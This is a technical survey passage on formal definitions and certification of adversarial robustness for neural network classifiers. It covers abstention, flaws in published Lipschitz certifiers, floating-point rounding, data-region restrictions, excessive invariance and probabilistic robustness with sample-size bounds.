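### Pushing an input into abstention

The definition allows an attacker to turn a correct answer into ⊥. In the running example, the classifier labels 0.6 as A, but a change of 0.5 gives 0.1, where it abstains. The same is possible for every input with 0.25 < |x| ≤ 0.75, which is another 10% of the domain. Whether this matters depends on what happens after an abstention. If a person reviews the rejected inputs, an attacker could create more work than that person can handle. A vehicle that has to steer needs a fallback that is safe even when an attacker triggers it.

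On a convex domain, any abstaining classifier that names at least two classes still has some inputs that a small change can push into abstention. Suppose instead that no permitted change could turn a named class into ⊥. Then no permitted change could turn ⊥ into a named class either, because undoing a change is a change of the same size. The symbol ⊥ would behave like one more label that must stay fixed, and G would meet the naive requirement. G would then have to be constant, so it could not name two classes.

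A designer can at least identify inputs that are safe from this. Suppose an input passes the ⊥ check at radius 1.5ε. A change of up to ε can reduce its lead over each rival by at most the amount the check allows for a distance of ε. The changed input still passes the check at ε/2, so the classifier outputs the same class instead of abstaining. In the running example, this applies to every input with |x| above 0.75.

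In the 2021 MNIST result, the network certified 62.8% of the test images correctly at a radius of 1.58, or about 1.5 times 1.05. If the same network abstained only on inputs that fail the check at 0.53, it would meet the global requirement at ε = 1.05. Those 62.8% of images would keep their correct class, with no abstention, under any change of up to 1.05. A requirement for a system that must avoid forced abstentions should set a minimum for this share as well as for VRA.

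### Errors in the certifier's code

A proof about the method doesn't cover mistakes in the program that implements it. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues published, and all three could make it certify inputs that were not robust.

The first flaw was in the calculation of spectral norms. To avoid division by zero, the code added $10^{-9}$ to a vector's length before dividing by it. In layers with very small weights, the vector could be much shorter than $10^{-9}$, and the code then underestimated the norm. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer, and doubled those in its last layer. These steps barely affect the true Lipschitz constants, but the code reported a VRA of 98.42% at radius 1.58, far above the 62.8% of the specially trained network. Tobler and colleagues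 found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images the code had certified.

The second flaw affected ties. When calculating the ⊥ score, the code should have left out only the winning class, but it left out every class whose score equalled the winner's. In the running example, both scores are 0 at x = 0, which lies on the decision boundary. The ⊥ score there should be 0.25, but this code would have made it minus infinity and certified the input at any radius. Someone who knows a network's weights can search for inputs that make all its scores equal, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks on three datasets.

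The third flaw came from rounding. With extremely small weights, the code calculated Lipschitz constants of exactly 0, and the classifier then never abstained.

The power method, the standard way to calculate spectral norms, can also cause problems even without coding errors. It repeatedly multiplies a vector to turn it towards the direction that the layer stretches most. If it stops early, the result is too low, which makes the certificates unsafe. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes further square roots to undo the repeated squaring.

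A layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged has a spectral norm of 2. Starting from a vector with two equal entries, the methods give:

| Rounds of multiplication | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both approach 2, but only the right-hand column is safe to use at every stage.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The proof covers the calculation of the Lipschitz constants and the final comparison of scores, and it assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. The program uses exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no unnoticed rounding.

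On networks trained with the method of Leino and colleagues, the verified certifier gives almost the same results as the original code:

| Dataset | L2 radius r | VRA, verified certifier | VRA, original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 0.25 | 79.54% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 36.17% |

The flaws therefore matter mainly when someone else supplies the network or the inputs. Tobler and colleagues consider the original code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for deployment. Their CIFAR-10 figure is low, compared with 78.1% elsewhere, because their certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (numbers added in each layer), which are much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best designs. Calculating the constants for that network took 19 hours, but checking each output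 afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds.

### Rounding in the network itself

The verified certifier still assumes that the network calculates its scores exactly. Real networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. A small rounding error can change the label when two scores are nearly equal. One of the certifier's developers examined this problem in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026).

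The certifier's Lipschitz constants are usually too high, which makes it cautious, but Murray shows that this caution doesn't always make up for the rounding errors. For all three networks in the table above, he found inputs that the verified certifier accepts even though the network, running in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, gives a different label to another input within the certified radius. These radii were tiny, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among real test images and their 8-bit neighbours found no failures at the radii in the table.

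An attacker who can choose the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added 1,000,000 to the value of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to compensate. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly, and constants added to a layer don't affect its Lipschitz constant, so the changes made practically no difference to the certifier. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the large values used up most of the available digits, and the rounding errors grew about a millionfold.

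The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another 8-bit image within that radius that the network labeled differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 images the certifier accepted. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss failures.

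A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this, because rounding can make a score jump between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's constant and adds separate allowances for rounding. Let $\hat f$ be the scores that the network actually computes, and let $K_{ij}$ be the Lipschitz constant for the difference between the scores of i and j. The new check accepts class j at x if, for every rival i,

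$$\hat f_j(x) - \hat f_i(x) \ >\ K_{ij}\,r + E_{x} + E_{r}$$

$E_x$ is the largest rounding error that the difference can have at x, and $E_r$ is the largest it can have at any input within distance r of x. Both are needed because the Lipschitz constant only bounds how much the exact difference changes from x to x′. $E_x$ bounds the gap between the computed and exact differences at x, and $E_r$ bounds the same gap at x′.

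Murray calculates the two allowances layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error from the previous layer by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of its values. The method also checks that no value becomes too large for the number format. If a developer can run the network at higher precision before deployment, measurements from that run can replace some of the worst-case estimates and reduce the allowances.

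The proof covers one certified input at a time, but the global requirement follows from it. Any input that passes the new check also passes the exact-arithmetic check, with the same class. The midpoint argument can then use the exact network, so the computer doesn't need to be able to represent the midpoint. If the classifier abstains whenever the new check fails at ε/2, two accepted inputs within ε of each other must have the same class even with rounding.

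The new check rejected all the false certificates Murray found, and on the altered networks it accepted nothing at the usual radii. The following table shows its performance penalty in 32-bit arithmetic on unaltered networks trained with the method of Leino and colleagues. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset with two classes, and the version of EMNIST used here has 62 classes of handwritten characters.

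| Dataset | Radius r | VRA, exact arithmetic assumed | VRA, worst-case rounding | VRA, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its VRA under worst-case assumptions. The EMNIST network has the same design but loses less than one point, so the size of the network doesn't explain the loss. Murray attributes it to the size of the inputs relative to the radius r. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the lead that the check already requires grows with r. The largest input norm he allows for is about 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 but only 35 times on EMNIST.

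The rounding allowances had no measurable effect in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no inputs on any of the networks. A certificate should therefore specify the number format in which the network will run.

Murray's method is also much faster than the earlier one. It calculates the CIFAR-10 network's constants in 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the rounding error. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the Python program has not been proved correct. Tobler and colleagues' certifier has verified code, but it ignores rounding in the network.

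## Restricting the requirement to a region of inputs

Confidence thresholds and abstention both exempt inputs based on the classifier's own scores. Exemptions can instead be based on where the data lies. Real inputs usually fill only part of the domain, so the definition can require labels to stay fixed there and exempt the rest.

Let R be the region where real inputs occur. The original-only version of the requirement applies whenever the original input lies in R, wherever the changed input lies:

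$$\forall x \in R,\ \forall x' \in D:\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F(x') = F(x)$$

The both-inputs version applies only when the changed input lies in R too:

$$\forall x, x' \in R:\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F(x') = F(x)$$

Suppose real inputs in the running example occur only in [−5, −1] and [1, 5]. The original-only version then holds for every ε below 1 but fails at ε = 1, because a change of 1 turns −1 into 0, which gets label A. The both-inputs version holds for every ε below 2, the distance between the two parts of R.

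An attacker or a faulty sensor can produce inputs outside R, and only the original-only version covers them. If the network switched labels at 0.99 instead of 0, the both-inputs version would still hold for every ε below 2, yet lowering an input from 1 to 0.98 would change its label. The original-only version would hold only up to ε = 0.01. On a convex domain, the original-only version at ε implies the both-inputs version at 2ε, as with one-sided and two-sided confidence thresholds.

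### How far apart the classes must be

As with gaps in the domain, a classifier that labels all of R correctly can satisfy the both-inputs version only if the classes are more than ε apart. On a convex domain, it can satisfy the original-only version only if they are more than 2ε apart.

A gap of more than 2ε is also enough. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove this with a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest point in R. An input from class j starts at distance 0 from class j and more than 2ε from every other class. After a change of up to ε, it is at most ε from class j and still more than ε from the others, so its label stays the same. (Their theorem also allows a gap of exactly 2ε, which is slightly too generous. In the running example at ε = 1, the input 0 would need both labels.)

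They then measured the gaps in four image datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of the classes in ImageNet, a large image collection. All distances in this table are in L∞. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images of different classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | ε must be below |
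|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The usual radius is below the limit on every dataset, so some classifier is both accurate and robust on these images. However, the table leaves out a duplicate image with conflicting labels in SVHN and three pairs of duplicates in Restricted ImageNet. With those included, the distance between classes in those datasets is 0 and no radius works.

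These distances are also measured only between collected images, and adding images can only reduce them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish a gap in the underlying distribution. There may be no gap if some inputs could belong to either of two classes, such as a digit that half of all readers take for a 1 and half for a 7. The error rate that such ambiguity imposes on even the best classifier is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that with n classes, the unavoidable error under a robustness requirement is at least n/(n − 1) times the Bayes error, which is double for two classes. The factor arises because the bound counts every ambiguous input as an error, whereas the best guess at such an input is wrong at most (n − 1)/n of the time. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic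 Robust Accuracy* (2024) finds that ambiguity also limits the accuracy possible under requirements that let a small share of the altered inputs change label.

A robust classifier can be hard to learn even when there is a wide gap between the classes. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies separated classes for which the number of examples needed to learn an accurate linear classifier doesn't depend on the number of input features, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows in proportion to the number of features.

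### Clusters of labelled inputs

The requirement can't be written down until R is specified. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) builds R from labelled data. It groups the inputs into as many clusters as there are labels, then splits any cluster that contains more than one label, and repeats until every cluster has a single label. Each cluster becomes a ball around its centre. The radius is the average distance of the cluster's members from the centre, because inputs further out may belong to another class. *DeepSafe* skips clusters with few members for their size.

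The classifier must give every input in a ball the cluster's label. No ε is needed, because two inputs in the same ball must have the same label however far apart they are. The method assumes that the true class never changes inside a ball.

Gopinath and colleagues grouped about 2.66 million labelled inputs for one ACAS Xu network into clusters, 7,100 of which had more than one member. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. It proved 18 of them safe against every wrong label and 9 against some, ran out of time on 3, and found counterexamples in 6. The paper doesn't give a result for the other 4. The proofs cover only part of each cluster's L2 ball, because Reluplex can't handle L2 distance. It instead checked the L1 ball of the same radius, where L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes in all coordinates. With five inputs, the L1 ball has about 5% of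 the volume of the L2 ball.

On MNIST, Reluplex found counterexamples in all ten of the densest clusters.

A badly drawn cluster can produce a counterexample that isn't a mistake by the network. The developers of the ACAS Xu networks therefore also required a counterexample to share three of its five values with nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Two of the six clusters then had no counterexamples left. The developers accepted the counterexamples in the other four as genuine but considered them unimportant border cases.

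The opposite error is harder to notice because nothing in the verifier's output would reveal it. If part of a ball truly belongs to another class and the network gives it the cluster's label, the proof succeeds even though the network is wrong. Gopinath and colleagues call this an invalid safety region and say it can happen when the training data are not representative.

Downing and Bultan's *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simpler region, made up of balls of the same radius around every labelled input. Where balls of different classes overlap, the method treats the correct label as uncertain and reports no faults. In the running example, balls of radius 1.2 around −1 and 1 overlap between −0.2 and 0.2, so the label can switch there without a violation. The exemption depends on having labelled inputs of both classes near the boundary. When ε is less than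 half the distance between the classes, as in every row of the table above, no balls of different classes overlap, so the exemption never applies. Downing and Bultan's tool tests only sampled points, so finding no faults does not prove that the classifier is robust.

### Partitions by category

The fairness verifiers that compare only inputs in the same category treat each category as a separate region. This assumes that the label should change only when the category does, which is rarely true for numerical inputs.

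Athavale and colleagues illustrate two resulting errors. One is a false alarm, in which two close inputs on either side of a legitimate boundary count as a violation even if the network has low confidence in both answers. The other is a missed violation, in which the network is confident and the inputs are close, but the verifier never compares them because they belong to different categories. False alarms appear in the verifier's output, but somebody has to look for missed violations separately.

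### The range of a generative model

A generative model is a network that turns random numbers into realistic images. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use the images it can produce as the region. They train one generator $G_c$ for each class c and measure the change in the random numbers z, not in the pixels:

$$\|z-z'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ F(G_c(z')) = c$$

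For each class, this must hold for all but a stated share of the random inputs z.

Using a separate generator for each class matters. If one generator produced all ten digits, and the label had to stay fixed under every change of up to ε in z, then every generated image would have to get the same label. This is because the possible values of z form a convex set, so the chain proof would apply to the generator and classifier combined.

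The definition assumes that the generators produce a wide variety of images, that nearly all of these are realistic, and that similar random numbers give similar images. To test realism, Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people. Four of the images were nonsensical or showed the wrong digit, so a classifier's failures on a few percent of generated images may be caused by the generator. The two nearby values of z that form a counterexample may also produce quite different images, so someone has to inspect the images.

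It is harder to tell what a generator leaves out. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit dataset, and both gave nearly the same results for every classifier they tried. But the halves came from the same source, so both generators could have missed the same real inputs. The inputs a generator leaves out can affect a classifier's score. In another of their experiments, three ordinary classifiers scored above 99.7% on the MNIST test set and about 99% on images from a generator trained on ordinary MNIST digits, but only about 93% when the generator was also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

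This requirement applies only when both inputs come from the generator, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adds noise that the generator would never produce. It was also too slow to check in 2019. Checking one value of z took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes on a medium-sized network, and a good estimate needed tens of thousands of values. Fijalkow and Gupta searched for counterexamples instead and found them within a minute.

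### Radii that vary by input

A single ε has to suit the narrowest gap in the data. In the running example, the original-only version requires ε below 1, even though an input of 4 could change by much more without coming near class B. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, therefore give each input its own region, for problems with two classes. It contains every point that is closer to that input than to any real input of the other class:

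$$V_x = \{x' : \|x-x'\| < \|x'-z\|\ \text{for every } z \in R \text{ of the other class}\}$$

Inputs for which both classes are equally likely count as the other class here, and their own region is just the input itself.

In the running example, the region of 1 contains every input above 0, and the region of 4 contains every input above 1.5. Each region extends at least half the distance to the nearest real input of the other class, and further in directions that lead away from that class.

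The classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest real input meets this requirement. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that it is as accurate as any classifier can be, so requiring this kind of robustness does not lower the best achievable accuracy. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on larger regions around every input. In the running example, moving the boundary from 0 to −0.5 would enlarge the regions around inputs in class A but shrink those around some inputs in class B.

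If the classes have no gap between them, some regions become tiny. In one of the paper's examples, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an input x belongs to the positive class with probability x. The more likely class changes at 0.5, so an input of 0.51 is protected only down to 0.505. A requirement with variable radii should therefore state how many inputs have a radius large enough to be useful.

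The definition also assumes that the true distribution is known, but in practice people have to estimate it from data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that some ordinary methods approach the ideal classifier as data accumulate. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the k closest training examples, does so if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples but more slowly than the number itself. If k grows more slowly than the logarithm, the classifier can reach the best possible accuracy without reaching the best possible robustness. With a finite sample, the closest known input of the other class is usually further away than the closest possible one, so regions calculated from the sample tend to be too large.

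### Whether anyone can describe the region

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that restricting a requirement to meaningful inputs needs a formal description of those inputs, which is "generally nonexistent". This is hard to dispute for images, because nobody has a formula that separates possible photographs from impossible ones.

A good enough description of R would also nearly solve the classification problem, leaving little need for a neural network. Suppose that R splits into groups of inputs linked by steps of at most ε, and that each group truly belongs to one class. One labelled example from each group would then be enough to classify everything in R correctly. If some group contains two true classes, any classifier that satisfies the both-inputs version must misclassify some of that group's inputs.

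Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid having to define "meaningful" inputs by using a confidence threshold, which covers any meaningful input with a high enough margin. But nonsense images can raise the threshold until it exempts most of the images that a region is supposed to protect, as happened on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

The cluster method instead describes only part of R. A proof for 18 dense clusters covers only inputs in those clusters, and it is useful if a system can recognise when an input lies in one of them. This works better for sensor readings than for images. The inputs of ACAS Xu have physical meanings, so its developers could say which counterexamples were plausible.

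Physical operating ranges are easy to write down, but they are not enough on their own, because they usually form a convex box.

### When the radius is too large

The original-only version also assumes that inputs outside R belong to the same class as any real input within ε of them. Suppose that in the running example the true dividing line is at 0.6. To meet the requirement at ε = 0.9, the network has to give label A to every input from 0.1 to 1.9, because all of these are within 0.9 of 1. The network does so, and therefore mislabels the inputs between 0.1 and 0.6, whose correct class is B.

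Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. They define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that turns x into an input of another true class. In the example, ε*(1) is 0.4, so a classifier that meets the requirement with a larger radius must misclassify some input. Half the distance between the classes in R is 1, so someone who measured only the gap in the data would have expected ε = 0.9 to be safe.

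The same thing happens on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues altered test images to resemble other digits, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount, and asked 40 people to label them. They counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3, an automated method changed 21% of the digits and editing by hand changed 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The class distances in the table above permit any radius below 0.368, so a radius of 0.3 passes that test even though some images within it show a different digit. (At 0.5, every MNIST image can become the same uniform grey.)

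Networks trained for robustness did worse on these images. On those that people relabelled at the 0.3 limit, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did. Another network had a certificate, a proof that it labels 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but the label people chose only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it gave the label people chose 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong label for many of these images.

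Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite supply of them might not include the altered images. A network can therefore rely on features that happen to work in MNIST, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 there.

A smaller radius helps only partly. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. The size of a change doesn't determine whether it changes the class of the input. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of the same L2 size to a photograph of a goldfinch, where one is barely visible noise and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. No single radius can treat both correctly. A distance that always put inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would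 solve this, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since one labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every other input.

The problem also occurs at 8/255, the usual radius on CIFAR-10, although the class distances there permit any radius below about 27/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best network at that usual radius and fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object, so requiring the network to keep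 the original label on them is arbitrary but doesn't contradict another true class.

Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three labellers from one team are too few to establish the exact number. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people, so it probably missed other images whose class can change within 8/255. It is therefore worth having people label images altered by the full ε, including some deliberately edited to look like another class, before fixing ε for an original-only requirement.

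## Requiring robustness with a stated probability

The repairs so far allow no violations among the inputs they cover. A probabilistic requirement can cover every input but allow a small share of them to fail. It needs a probability distribution P over inputs that describes how often the classifier will receive each one. In the running example, P is uniform, so every x between −5 and 5 is equally likely.

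### Three different probabilities

A claim that a classifier is "robust with 99% probability" could refer to any of three quantities.

The non-robust share is the probability that an input has a differently labelled input within ε:

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big(\exists x'\!:\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \wedge\ F(x') \neq F(x)\big)$$

In the running example it is 10%, because the inputs within 0.5 of 0 make up a tenth of the domain.

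The random-change rate is the probability that a random change of up to ε alters the label of a random input:

$$\Pr_{x \sim P,\ x' \sim U(x,\varepsilon)}\big(F(x') \neq F(x)\big)$$

Here x′ is drawn from U(x, ε), the uniform distribution over all points within ε of x. For example, a random change of up to 0.5 turns 0.3 into a number between −0.2 and 0.8, which is negative with a probability of 20%. Inputs within 0.5 of 0 change sign with an average probability of 25%. These inputs are 10% of the domain, so the random-change rate is 2.5%.

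The error rate β of a statistical test is the probability that it gives a wrong result because of an unlucky sample. Suppose a test passes a classifier if 20 random inputs are all locally robust. A tenth of the inputs in the running example are not robust, but it would still pass with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The non-robust share and the random-change rate can differ widely. A classifier that outputs A everywhere except at x = 0 has a non-robust share of 10% and a random-change rate of 0, because a random change almost never lands exactly on 0.

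### How many samples a claim needs

Suppose we want to estimate either of the first two quantities by sampling. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent results is likely to be from the true value. For yes-or-no results, the estimate is within a of the truth, except with probability β, if

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2a^2}$$

For a = 0.01 and β = 0.01, this gives 26,492 samples. In the running example, the non-robust share estimated from a sample of that size would fall between 9% and 11% at least 99% of the time. Halving a to 0.005 quadruples the number of samples.

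Showing that failures are rare takes fewer samples. If the true failure probability is p or more, n independent samples contain no failure with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to β gives

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 0.001 and β = 0.01, 4,603 samples without a failure are needed. Lowering p to one in a million, with the same β, raises the number to about 4.6 million.

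The tester has to fix n in advance and accept the result. Someone who keeps drawing new sets of 4,603 samples until one set has no failures has an even chance of getting such a set within 69 attempts, even if the true failure probability is 0.001. A test planned from the start to allow one failure needs about 6,640 samples for the same guarantee.

Neither formula depends on the size of the network or the number of input features, but the computation needed for each sample does. A sample takes two runs of the network when estimating the random-change rate, and a full local robustness check when estimating the non-robust share. That check may be slow or inconclusive. Counting inconclusive checks as failures keeps the upper bound valid.

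A failure probability of 0.001 may still be too high. A system that classifies 30 independent images a second would receive a non-robust one about every 33 seconds.

### Definitions based on random changes

In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue that global robustness is too strict for systems that nobody is attacking, because a violation may involve inputs that will practically never occur. They draw both inputs from P and consider only pairs that happen to be close:

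$$\Pr_{x,x' \sim P}\big(\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le K\|x-x'\| \ \big|\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon\big) \ \ge\ 1-p$$

This is a Lipschitz condition that is allowed to fail for a share p of the close pairs. Like other limits on scores, it doesn't guarantee that close inputs get the same label. The running example meets it with K = 1 and p = 0, although about 2.6% of its close pairs have different labels.

Because both inputs are drawn from P, the requirement also doesn't cover unusual noise. MNIST images of different digits are far apart in L∞, so two naturally occurring images within 0.1 of each other nearly always show the same digit. The definition therefore resembles a requirement that applies only when both inputs lie in a data region.

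To check the property, Mangal and colleagues work backwards through two copies of the network to find a set that contains every violating pair. They then sample only inside that set and weight the results by how likely each pair is, a technique called importance sampling. In the running example, close pairs with different labels occur only when both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Only 1% of random pairs lie there, but a quarter of those are violations, so sampling there finds violations 100 times as often. The paper describes the algorithm but reports no experiments.

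Other methods fix the original input and randomize only the change to it. This allows larger radii than a worst-case guarantee. On one MNIST network, *PROVEN* (2018) reports an average certified radius of 0.026 for worst-case changes and 0.037 for random noise when the label must hold with 99.99% probability.

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates the probability that a random change to one input causes a misclassification. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends this to a whole class of inputs. Its score for a class is the probability that a random change of up to ε moves the network's confidence in that class by less than a set amount. This relaxes the score tolerance described earlier by allowing some input changes to exceed the limit. gRoMA samples images of the class, estimates this probability around each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results.

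They tested a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images per class, an L∞ radius of 0.04 and a permitted confidence change of 0.07. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, and testing each class took less than 21 minutes. The paper concludes that the airplane class is significantly more robust than the others. But the statistical tolerance was 5 percentage points, more than ten times the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The airplane images also focused on one aircraft model, the Airbus A320-200.

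Even the 5-point tolerance depends on a strong assumption. Levy and colleagues report error rates below 0.16% because they assume that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average, which they estimate from the same images. The estimate will miss a few unusual, very fragile images if none of them is in the sample. Without this assumption, scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful two-sided guarantee at that tolerance with 100 images. An error rate of 1% would take 1,060 images.

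An average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across inputs. A 1% rate could mean that every input gets a different label under 1% of random changes, or that 2% of inputs do under half of them. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports a cumulative curve of the risk over many randomly generated inputs. To save time, it estimates the risk carefully for only some inputs and fits a linear model that predicts the risk for the rest from their margins under random changes. The curve is therefore reliable only if the model's predictions are.

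### Tower robustness and nested probabilities

One way to track the spread is to call an input acceptable if at most a share q of its neighbours get a wrong label, and to require most inputs to be acceptable. In the running example, assuming its labels are correct, 92% of inputs are acceptable at q = 10% and 90.2% at q = 1%.

Mu and Lim object that this definition puts one probability inside another. A finite sample gives only an estimate of the inner probability, so a practical claim also needs an error rate. The claim is then about the probability that a probability exceeds a tolerance, at some significance level. They argue that the extra parameters make such claims hard to interpret and that results for different values of q are hard to compare.

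The nested figure can also look better than the network's average performance. If 10% of every input's neighbours are misclassified, all inputs are acceptable at q = 10%, but a random neighbour still has a 10% chance of getting the wrong label.

Their alternative, tower robustness, is a single probability. It is the chance that the network gives the correct label after a random change:

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim P,\ x' \sim U(x,\varepsilon)}\big(F(x') = y\big)$$

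Here y is the true class of the original input x. The name comes from the tower law, by which averaging over neighbours and then over inputs gives the same result as averaging over both at once. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already used a similar averaged risk, the probability that a model misclassifies a perturbed example.

Mu and Lim prove that tower robustness is at least the share of inputs with a deterministic certificate of correct and robust classification. So a network with a verified-robust accuracy of 62.8% at some radius has a tower robustness of at least 62.8% at that radius, apart from sampling error in the test set.

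Since tower robustness counts correct answers, it can't distinguish inaccuracy from instability. If the true dividing line in the running example is at 0, tower robustness is 97.5%. If the true line is at 1, the network mislabels every input from 0 up to 1, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. Tower robustness is also exactly 90%, because random changes fix as many answers as they spoil. The random-change rate is 2.5% in both cases.

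Mu and Lim also propose calculating bounds on tower robustness from the share of inputs that pass a test of whether they are acceptable. These bounds can be wide. If 90% of inputs pass at q = 1% with a 5% error rate, the bounds are 80.1% and 99.9%. Estimating tower robustness directly is simpler. For each of 26,492 labelled inputs, the tester makes one random change and checks whether the network's answer is correct. With 99% probability, the share of correct answers is within one percentage point of the true value.

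For the test on each input, the paper recommends an exact binomial calculation instead of a common approximation, the Agresti–Coull interval. In its example, 2 of 30 neighbours are misclassified and the tolerance is 1%. The exact test finds no evidence that the true share of misclassified neighbours is at most 1%. The paper mistakenly treats the approximation's lower limit of 1.53% as evidence that the share is at most 1%. A lower limit above 1% is evidence that the share is larger, so the two methods agree in this example. Even if all 30 neighbours were classified correctly, they would be too few to establish a share below 1%, which takes 299 correct neighbours at a 5% significance level.

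### Certifying all confidence thresholds with one sample

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, allow exceptions to the one-sided confidence requirement. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest differently labelled input. Their requirement is

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\big(r(x) < \varepsilon \ \big|\ \mathrm{conf}(x) \ge \kappa\big) \ <\ p$$

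so among inputs with confidence of at least κ, fewer than a share p may have a differently labelled input closer than ε. In the running example at ε = 0.5, this share is 10% with no threshold, 6.2% at κ = 0.55, and 0 above 0.622.

Checking one choice of ε and κ needs only the sampling formulas above. But people want to choose these values after seeing the results, and a sample large enough for one choice may be misleading for another among the infinitely many possible. Blohm and colleagues solve this with an ε-net. The ε in that name is a probability, so we write it as η here.

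They draw random inputs and run a local robustness check on each, which gives r(x). Each input is then a point in the plane with coordinates r(x) and confidence. For any ε and κ, the violating inputs are those in the region where r(x) is below ε and confidence is at least κ. The sample is an η-net if it contains a point in every such region whose probability is at least η. In that case, any such region with no sampled points has probability below η.

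A random sample of size n is an η-net, except with probability β, if

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{2}{\eta \ln 2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\,\ln(2n) - \ln\big(1-e^{-n\eta/8}\big)\Big)$$

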